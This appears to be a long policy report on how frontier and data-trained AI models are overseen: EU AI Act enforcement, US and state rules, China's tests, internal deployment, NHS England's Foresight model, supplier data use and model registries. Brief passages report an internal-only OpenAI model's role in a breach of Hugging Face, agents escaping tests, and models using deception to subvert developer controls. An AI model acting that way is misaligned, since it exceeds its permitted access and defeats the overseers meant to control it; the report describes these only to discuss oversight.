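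The EU AI Act's duty to report covers serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they lead to, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act made OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face reportable but may not do the same for future incidents. If an agent escapes from a test and its developer catches it before it does any damage, the event may not meet the definition, even though an overseer would learn almost as much about the model's abilities from it as from a harmful escape.

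### The Commission's powers, and the 36 people who use them

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

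Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and that its powers cover any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. Under the Act, companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request for information. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

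The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documentation ready. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

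In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

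These are sensible questions, but the companies supply the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Anthropic gave a six-person METR team access like that of its own employees. At six people per developer, the unit could examine six developers closely, but it would have nobody left to read the documents that other companies send in.

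Several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, make a related complaint in an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare, so the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Verifying computing power matters most, because developers add up their own operations. A developer that reported too low a total could stay out of the systemic-risk category, and the AI Office might never ask it the additional questions. The groups and researchers also call on the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

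### Washington's classified tests

No US federal statute requires developers to test frontier models before releasing them. In 2023 President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, but President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Trump's own approach, based on Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, relies on cooperation and focuses on hacking.

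The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

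A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

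This is the most direct capability rule discussed here in that it depends on what a model can do in a test. A small model with exceptional hacking skill would count even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the rule measures only hacking skill, so the published-papers model would never qualify, however dangerous its chemistry skills.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the government drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the danger. Earlier agreements gave the government's standards institute, NIST, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but did not cover every frontier company or make the test results public.

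### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

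By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the rules to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the companies that had previewed the rules were the big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. In September the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents under freedom of information law. The government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

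Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because later models might train on them. But publishing the procedure, including how a developer applies, how long the review takes and whether the developer can contest a decision, would not help any model pass a hacking test.

Another objection, from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The independent assessment would take more time and resources, which the Federation considers manageable.

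The importance of the double role depends on how voluntary the system is in practice. The officials whom the director must consult all belong to the same administration, so consulting them does not replace an outside check. But if developers can refuse without consequences, mistakenly designating a model would at most delay a company that had agreed to the delay. Failing to designate a dangerous model would be more serious, and outsiders would have no way to discover the mistake.

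Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, which supports Conner's description. The order itself does not give the administration that power, but a developer that has seen the government stop a competitor's model may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

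The independence of the government's other testers is also in doubt. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The administration has also obtained promises directly from the companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed an accord with Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for internal controls on models' capabilities, an in-house team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The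 auditor could examine skills that the NSA's tests leave out, because the accord also mentions biological and chemical threats.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts any later fine-tuning toward that total. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

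A large developer must publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role in them.

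Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident excludes many incidents in which nobody is hurt. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

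In effect, SB 53 lets each developer write its own standard and then holds the developer to it. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk or give the state power to test models itself. If a company breaks its own plan, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3%. The public plan may still help outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did.

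New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

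The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments replaced that prohibition with disclosure requirements.

Congress could also override both laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan draft published in June 2026 would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. The Justice Department has already intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, though that law concerns decisions about people rather than the capabilities of frontier models.

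### What China tests

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. These conditions do not include a compute threshold, so they can apply to small models as well as large ones.

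In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on how to do the assessment, which it later developed into a national standard. The provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also tests the model on questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

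Such tests measure how a service responds rather than what its model can do. The model trained on published papers could pass by refusing every question about poisons while retaining the knowledge to answer them. The assessment is a more specific check on a chatbot's conduct than anything in SB 53, but it provides little evidence of retained capabilities.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, discusses the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but it is non-binding guidance. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state, in general terms, to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks.

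The authorities can order a provider to suspend a running service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who tests | Duties after release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption, or a Commission decision | The developer; the Commission can also test | Yes, throughout the model's lifecycle | The Commission, with fines for companies that disobey |
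| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking skill above a classified threshold; participation is voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer gives them access | None | Nobody under the order |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | The developer, following its own published plan | Yes, including incident reports and a yearly review of the plan | Nobody under the act; the attorney general can seek penalties |
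| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds as in California | The developer | Yes, including incident reports within 72 hours | Nobody under the act; the state can seek penalties |
| China's Interim Measures | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | The provider | Yes, including correction of unlawful output | The authorities, by suspending the service |

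### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model without selling it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. The practice became more controversial after the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

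As that breach showed, a model can harm other companies even if its developer never releases it. If duties began only at release, a company that judged its model too dangerous to sell would have fewer duties than one that judged its model safe.

It is unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act's rules on models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and a purely internal model is not placed on the market. Its rules on AI systems are broader. They also cover companies that put a system into service for their own use in the EU, and foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use there. Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume the Act doesn't apply to a model they keep in-house.

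*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the Act's scope that would cover internal deployment, then tests them against possible objections. It gives particular attention to the exemption for models used solely for scientific research, which is separate from the Act's exemption for work before release.

The Act's preamble can be cited both for and against applying the Act's duties to models that developers use only internally. It treats a model as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. According to the preamble, the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, except for models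 used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by itself.

Under these passages, the case for coverage is fairly strong when a company's staff use an unreleased model every day to run its business or maintain its products, because that is more than research. The case is weakest when the model only helps to develop the next model. Yet Apollo Research considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential and potentially concerning uses of internal models, so the exemptions apply most clearly to a use that may be among the most dangerous. A court could narrow the research exemption by holding that research "solely" for science does not include commercial development, but the exemption for work before release would remain.

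In the United States, Executive Order 14409 lets a developer consult the government about a model still in development. But the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, so they have no start date if the developer never plans to release the model. The White House accord covers controls during both training and deployment, which means the companies should monitor unreleased models too, but nobody can enforce it.

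SB 53 addresses internal use most explicitly. Large developers must publish a plan explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, and the state has no right to test the models they describe. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

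The Dublin company could therefore keep its model trained on published papers off the market and sell only the compounds that its chemists discover with the model's help. Under the AI Act's preamble, the model would probably be too essential to the company's products to count as a purely internal tool. If it were also general enough to be a general-purpose model, the company would have to document its training and testing for the AI Office. But because its training used only 1.7 × 10²³ operations, the Act's rules on models would not require anyone to test whether it could plan how to make a poison, unless the Commission classified it as a systemic risk.

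## What happens to models trained on records held in confidence?

Hospitals, police forces and tax offices hold records that, unlike the public papers the Dublin company used to train its model, few outsiders may see. Some of these institutions let approved researchers analyse the records under supervision. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues (2022) report in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* that universities and companies increasingly want to train AI models on such records. An institution that agrees must decide who may have the finished model and what to do with it once the records are due for deletion.

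### Checking what leaves a secure data environment

A secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, is a closed computer system in which approved researchers can analyse records but not copy them out. Staff check every file a researcher wants to export, as the British research programme DARE UK explains. This check is routine for ordinary statistics. If a researcher wants to export a table of diagnoses by town, staff look for counts so small that they might identify a patient, and they remove the figure or merge two towns.

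Staff at trusted research environments cannot check a model for confidential records by reading it. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the public summary of an eight-month British project, explains that even simple models are too complex for that. It adds that a researcher might include confidential records in a model by accident or on purpose. Some environments banned machine learning because their staff did not know how to handle it. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) found that few environments supported model training, partly because they lacked practical guidance on releasing models.

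In GRAIMATTER's approach, checkers attack a model before its release. They try membership inference and then attribute inference, comparing the model's behaviour on the training records with its behaviour on similar records that the researcher never used. The project could not set one pass mark for all models, because a safe result depends on the dataset and the type of model, so an expert has to run several tests and interpret the results.

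The environment can also keep the model and let outsiders send it queries. Outsiders then cannot study the weights, and staff can watch for suspicious requests, such as a long series of questions about nearly identical patients.

### A test that ignores general skill

Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) turned this approach into free software called SACRO-ML, described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Before training, the software warns researchers about risky settings, including some that are the default in common software. For example, a decision tree sorts patients into groups by a series of questions, and the default setting allows a final group to contain a single patient. The environment's staff set a safer minimum group size in a file that researchers cannot edit.

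The other part is an attack on the finished model. Since staff can't control what attacks people will invent after a release, Smith and colleagues try to estimate the worst case. They give the simulated attacker more information than a real one would have, including which records the researcher used for training.

One of the attacks tries to fill in a missing fact. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from age, weight, smoking and other details. The software takes a patient's record, removes the entry for smoking, and tries every possible entry in its place. If one of them makes the model more confident than all the others, and confident enough to pass a set threshold, the software guesses that entry. Otherwise it makes no guess. It repeats this for patients in the training data and for patients outside it, then calculates an attribute risk ratio:

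$$\text{ARR}(a) = \frac{p_{\text{train}}(a)}{p_{\text{test}}(a)}$$

Here *a* is the missing fact, and the two values of *p* are the shares of training patients and of other patients for whom the software guesses it correctly. If those shares are 30% and 20%, the ratio is 1.5 and the model is leaking information about the training patients. If both shares are 30%, the ratio is 1, which Smith and colleagues do not count as a leak because any useful model contains some general information.

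This is a reasonable way to protect the patients in the dataset, but a model could pass and still help an insurer guess the smoking habits of strangers. The checkers look for retained content and facts about particular people, and the ratio is designed to exclude what the model can infer about everyone else.

The method is also still hard to apply. SACRO-ML's checks before training cover mainly conventional models such as decision trees, plus neural networks built with one common software library. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes checking models for release as a specialist activity with many unresolved issues. Some of the researchers behind GRAIMATTER presented a follow-up framework, RELEASE-AI, in autumn 2025, according to the University of Dundee.

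### Foresight

The largest known British case is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained inside NHS England's secure data environment. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the records cover about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied the computing power without access to the data or the model.

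The dispute was about permission to use the training data, which included records from general practitioners (GPs) that NHS England had begun collecting in 2020 for work on COVID-19. NHS England had agreed to share these records with a consortium studying COVID-19 and heart disease, which the charity Health Data Research UK ran through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre. Foresight began in 2023 as one project under that agreement.

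A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners complained that nobody had told it the COVID-19 records were being used to train an AI model (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The committee also questioned whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning, *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*). The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 4 June 2025). NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

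The campaign group medConfidential then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) argues that the consortium's own board had approved new projects that should have gone to NHS England's independent advisers. The group found no mention of the model in the advisers' public minutes. NHS England describes the approval process as rigorous and points out that members of the public took part in it.

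medConfidential is a partisan source, but what NHS England did next supports its criticism of the procedure. In June 2025 NHS England ended the consortium's separate approval route and sent the pending projects to its advisers, who did not support most of them.

The group also disputes the claim that researchers had stripped personal information from the records. The records no longer contained names, addresses, dates of birth or NHS numbers, but they still included the dates of medical events. If a woman has given birth three or more times, the combination of those dates is almost certainly unique to her, so someone who knows them could find the rest of her history. Anyone checking Foresight for release would have to test whether someone could recover such a sequence from the model.

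The trained model has stayed inside the environment, and as of July 2025 NHS England had refused every request to take it out. NHS England's page on the project, last edited that month, describes the work as paused. Outsiders have few ways to learn more. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its response to an information request, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

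If the original permission did not cover the training, NHS England will have to decide whether to keep the model, even if it deletes the GP records.

### Police and intelligence agencies

Since 2022, Article 33a of the Europol Regulation has let Europol, the EU's police agency, use personal data in research projects, including projects to train algorithms. Staff must work on a copy of the data in an isolated environment and erase that copy when the project ends or the storage period expires. Europol must also keep a full description of how it trained and tested the algorithms. As with the AI Act's sandboxes, the duty to erase applies to the personal data, and the article sets no expiry date for an algorithm trained on that data.

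In Britain, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ need a warrant to keep a bulk personal dataset, a collection of personal data mostly about people of no interest to them. Since 2024 such a warrant has lasted twelve months, after which the agency must renew it or give up the dataset. Whether the agency would also need a warrant for a model trained on the dataset depends on whether the model's weights are themselves a set of information that includes personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner and the European Data Protection Board disagreed about much the same question. The question matters in Britain because Parliament relaxed the rules for some datasets in 2024, which the agencies had sought partly to make it easier to train models.

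In June 2022 the CTIVD, which supervises the two Dutch intelligence services, upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. Such an order would cover any model trained on one of those datasets only if it named the model too, and the CTIVD would first have to know that the model existed.

An exit check of the kind GRAIMATTER recommends would help little here. It protects people when a model leaves the institution, but a police force or intelligence service is likely to use its model internally, even though the people affected are outside the institution.

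### What a supplier may keep

A client who gives confidential files to an AI supplier depends on the contract. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI, for instance, does not train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out.

Returning or deleting a client's files at the end of a contract does not undo any training the supplier has already done on them. The client needs a term that forbids training, or one that also covers any model trained on the files. The US government has chosen to restrict training. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to write a permanent ban into their AI contracts. The ban prevents a supplier from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the outputs the agency receives, to further train publicly or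 commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents.

Because the ban is "permanent", it continues after the contract ends. But it is still a data-use rule, and the agency would struggle to detect a breach by looking at the supplier's next model. American medical databases have the same difficulty with researchers who download records under an agreement that limits their use. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* questions whether anyone can enforce those limits. The databases often lack the staff and legal tools to monitor users, and temporarily suspending a user's access is unlikely to deter misuse.

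A client could ask for more. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text for engineers on an EU website, recommends that anyone who archives a model or passes it on either vet it thoroughly for privacy or protect it as carefully as the raw personal data. A hospital could make that a condition of its contract and require the supplier to keep a separate copy of the model for the hospital's work. The supplier would then find it harder to use what the model learned there for other clients, and would probably charge more.

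### Is a model like a former employee?

Suppose a supplier trains its model on a hospital's purchasing files. The model gets better at reading untidy invoices and also learns the discounts the hospital negotiated with drug companies. Under employment law, a clerk who learned the same things and then left the hospital may use her skill with invoices in a new job, but she may not reveal the discounts if they are trade secrets.

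In the 1980s, the English Court of Appeal considered what information a former employee may use in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler*. Fowler, a sales manager, had left a company that sold fresh chickens from refrigerated vans and started a rival business. His old employer objected to his use of what he knew about its customers, delivery routes and prices. The court allowed it because the information was not secret enough to be protected after he left. It told judges to consider, among other factors, how easily someone could separate the secret from other knowledge the employee was free to use.

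One factor in the *Faccenda* test, whether confidential information can be separated from general skill, applies well to models. A hospital can list its discounts and test whether the model will reveal them, but it cannot isolate the skill at handling invoices that the model gained from the hospital's files. Under the test, the supplier should have to remove the discounts but could keep the skill. The Munich court similarly distinguished song lyrics from the patterns in them.

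The reasons for the employment rule apply less easily to AI models. Courts let workers keep their skills largely because people who had to forget everything at each change of job could not earn a living. A supplier that has to retrain a model loses money. The public interest in spreading useful knowledge may justify letting the supplier keep the skill, but it is a weaker reason than protecting a person's livelihood.

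The supplier can offer the improved model to all of the hospital's competitors on the same day, whereas the clerk can work for only one or two of them. A court can order the clerk to keep the discounts secret because she knows which figures they are. But someone at another hospital who asks the model for a fair price may receive an answer based on the discounts without either hospital realising it.

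In other respects a court could be stricter with a supplier than with a person. It could order tests on an exact copy of the model or require the supplier to return to a version from before the training, neither of which is possible with the clerk's memory.

Business contracts already contain a version of the employee's privilege, called a residuals clause, which lets a company that receives confidential information keep using whatever its staff remember without notes. The clause usually refers to people's "unaided memory", which is limited and fades. A supplier that persuaded a client to extend the clause to its models would gain far more than the clause normally gives.

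### The mathematicians' Codex sessions

A dispute in September 2026 showed how little a customer can find out about what a supplier has kept. OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid motion can break down and carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on 15 August.

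OpenAI's attempt began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its agents finished four days later. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions, which held all the pair's drafts. By his account, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He wrote that he was accusing no one and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data.

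OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that the company's researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It concedes that OpenAI "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but calls this unlikely. The next day, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* a stronger statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI said that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex "over the last two months" could have affected the system, through training or otherwise.

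Two months is long enough to include the August breakthrough, but the project had been running for most of a year. The later statement therefore adds nothing to the first one about the earlier drafts.

OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's, and that even the results are different. For the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the pair solved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid, whereas OpenAI's agents solved one with no such force. These differences make it less likely that the model reproduced the pair's drafts. They are weaker evidence about whether training on the drafts could have made a model better at this kind of mathematics, since a more skilled model might well find a different proof.

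A second mathematician, Andreas Thom, raised the same concern about an earlier OpenAI result in his own field. He and his colleagues had discussed their work with ChatGPT, and he noticed that OpenAI showed detailed command of methods that were not the most obvious or promising. His published work with Gábor Kun could also explain this, since OpenAI had acknowledged that the result relied heavily on it. Thom argues that de-identification removes a mathematician's name but leaves the idea, according to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a story in *The Verge*. He wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets, because only OpenAI has the information that could settle the question.

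No published evidence shows that OpenAI trained on any of this work. Membership inference probably could not settle whether it did, because the method works poorly on single items in a very large training set, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's training records might be able to. If OpenAI did train on the work, and the users' settings allowed it, it may have broken no rule, since copyright does not protect mathematical ideas.

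### A known holder and a way out

NHS England held the only copy of Foresight, so critics did not have to trace others, and NHS England could suspend the project within weeks of the public announcement in May 2025. The exit check played no part, because nobody had yet released the model. The approvals process had failed to show the project to the doctors' representatives before training began, but NHS England could still correct that because the weights had not left its control.

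A model's release from a secure data environment is also a natural time to ask what the model is for. GRAIMATTER gives the example of a researcher who develops a model to decide which emergency department patients need help first. The health board that commissioned it may later want to share it with other boards. The ethics committee should consider such uses before training, and GRAIMATTER suggests that staff compare the intended use with the approved one before release. They could add a capability evaluation at the same time, which would cover what the attribute risk ratio leaves out.

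That would add to an already high cost. GRAIMATTER expects checks on models to remain more expensive than checks on statistics for the foreseeable future, and each environment would need to hire someone with substantial machine learning experience. Few health data teams could also judge whether a model had dangerous skills in chemistry or hacking.

The holder may not be impartial either. medConfidential objects that NHS England is investigating its own decisions. The Dublin company would have a stronger conflict of interest, since it holds the weights of its published-papers model and profits from selling access to them. The data-use rules it followed do not require anyone else to examine the model before the company publishes the weights.

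Once staff release a model from a secure environment, they can no longer control who attacks it or what people use it for. If they instead keep it inside and use it to answer queries, they can repeat the tests whenever someone finds a new attack, and withdraw the model if it fails.

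## Who could keep track of a model from training to retirement?

NHS England knew where the only copy of Foresight was, but nobody outside the Dublin company knows where every copy of the published-papers model is. No government requires the company to list the model, so an overseer might never learn that it exists, let alone that the company has retrained it or given someone a copy.

### What a register entry would contain

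*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each national government keep a register of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it. Each entry would name the legal entity responsible and an emergency contact, and give the number of weights, the computing power used in training, and the amount, type and source of the training data. The developer would also describe how it secures the weights and monitors the model after release, report the results of any capability evaluations, and state which parts of the model are public. A status field would show whether the model is on the market or has been recalled.

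The register would not set safety standards or require a licence. McKernon and colleagues thought that governments should collect information first, because safety testing in 2024 was too immature for them to enforce standards with confidence. A developer that failed to register would be fined a percentage of its turnover. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, so an unregistered model would also lose sales.

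Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department had just proposed would be a constant burden on developers, but they expected entries to go out of date if updated only once a year. For a model already on sale, the interval between updates matters less than the rule on changes.

### Linking a fine-tuned model to its source

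A model's name often covers many sets of weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 included eight models when the company described it in 2020, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty in 2024. They propose letting a developer register such a family together and describe only its most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by, for example, 20% in size, training compute, training data or the score on a test of a dangerous capability. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. All members of a family would have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open, which would discourage a developer from putting all its models into one family.

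This works for versions that one developer makes. When another company fine-tunes an open-weight model, someone has to decide who must file the new entry. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, and the site displays the resulting family tree, but it relies on what they declare.

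A register could also store a fingerprint of each weights file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An exact copy has the same fingerprint. But changing a single weight produces a different one, so an ordinary fingerprint cannot connect a fine-tuned model to its source.

### The registers that already exist

Governments have so far built registers for narrower purposes. After a mayoral order in 2019, New York City began listing the algorithmic tools its agencies use. China's register, based on rules issued in 2021, covers services that could influence public opinion. Providers must file their name, the service's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The EU's AI Act requires registration of high-risk systems, such as those used in education or policing, but McKernon and colleagues describe that register as mainly a contact directory. In 2024 they judged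 that none of these arrangements gave governments enough information about models' capabilities or security.

The AI Act comes closer by requiring the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (*Article 52*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The published-papers model is far below the compute threshold, so it would be listed only if the Commission decided to designate it. The Act also does not require the list to show who holds copies of a model.

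### How banks supervise their models

Banks have kept inventories of models for much longer. Their models are mostly statistical programs that estimate things like a borrower's chance of default, and an error can cost a lot of money. The main US guidance on supervising these models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it in April 2026. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

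A bank that builds a model to predict mortgage defaults enters it in an inventory while staff are still developing it. Before the first use, reviewers normally validate the model by examining its assumptions and data and comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. The bank continues to monitor it afterwards, because a model built during years of rising house prices may fail when prices fall. If its predictions drift too far from the results, the bank adjusts or rebuilds it. Someone who wants to use it for another purpose, such as credit cards, should first consider further analysis. The same principles apply to a model the bank buys, even if the seller withholds the code.

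The reviewers' job is to provide what the guidance calls "effective challenge". They need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. METR brought expertise and a good deal of independence to its reviews of Anthropic, but it could only publish its disagreement with the company, whereas a bank's reviewers are supposed to be able to hold a model back.

Banks' model inventories and validation teams do not always prevent mistakes. JPMorgan Chase had both in January 2012, when one of its trading units adopted a new model of its possible losses that cut the estimate by about half. The bank's reviewers had approved the model in a hurry. The unit went on to lose about $6 billion. The bank's inquiry found that staff had run the model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's records did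 let investigators work out what had gone wrong.

The 2026 revision loosened the system in ways that matter for retired models. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to include recently retired models in the inventory and review every model at least once a year. The new text describes an inventory of models "under development or in use" and lets each bank decide how often to review them. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

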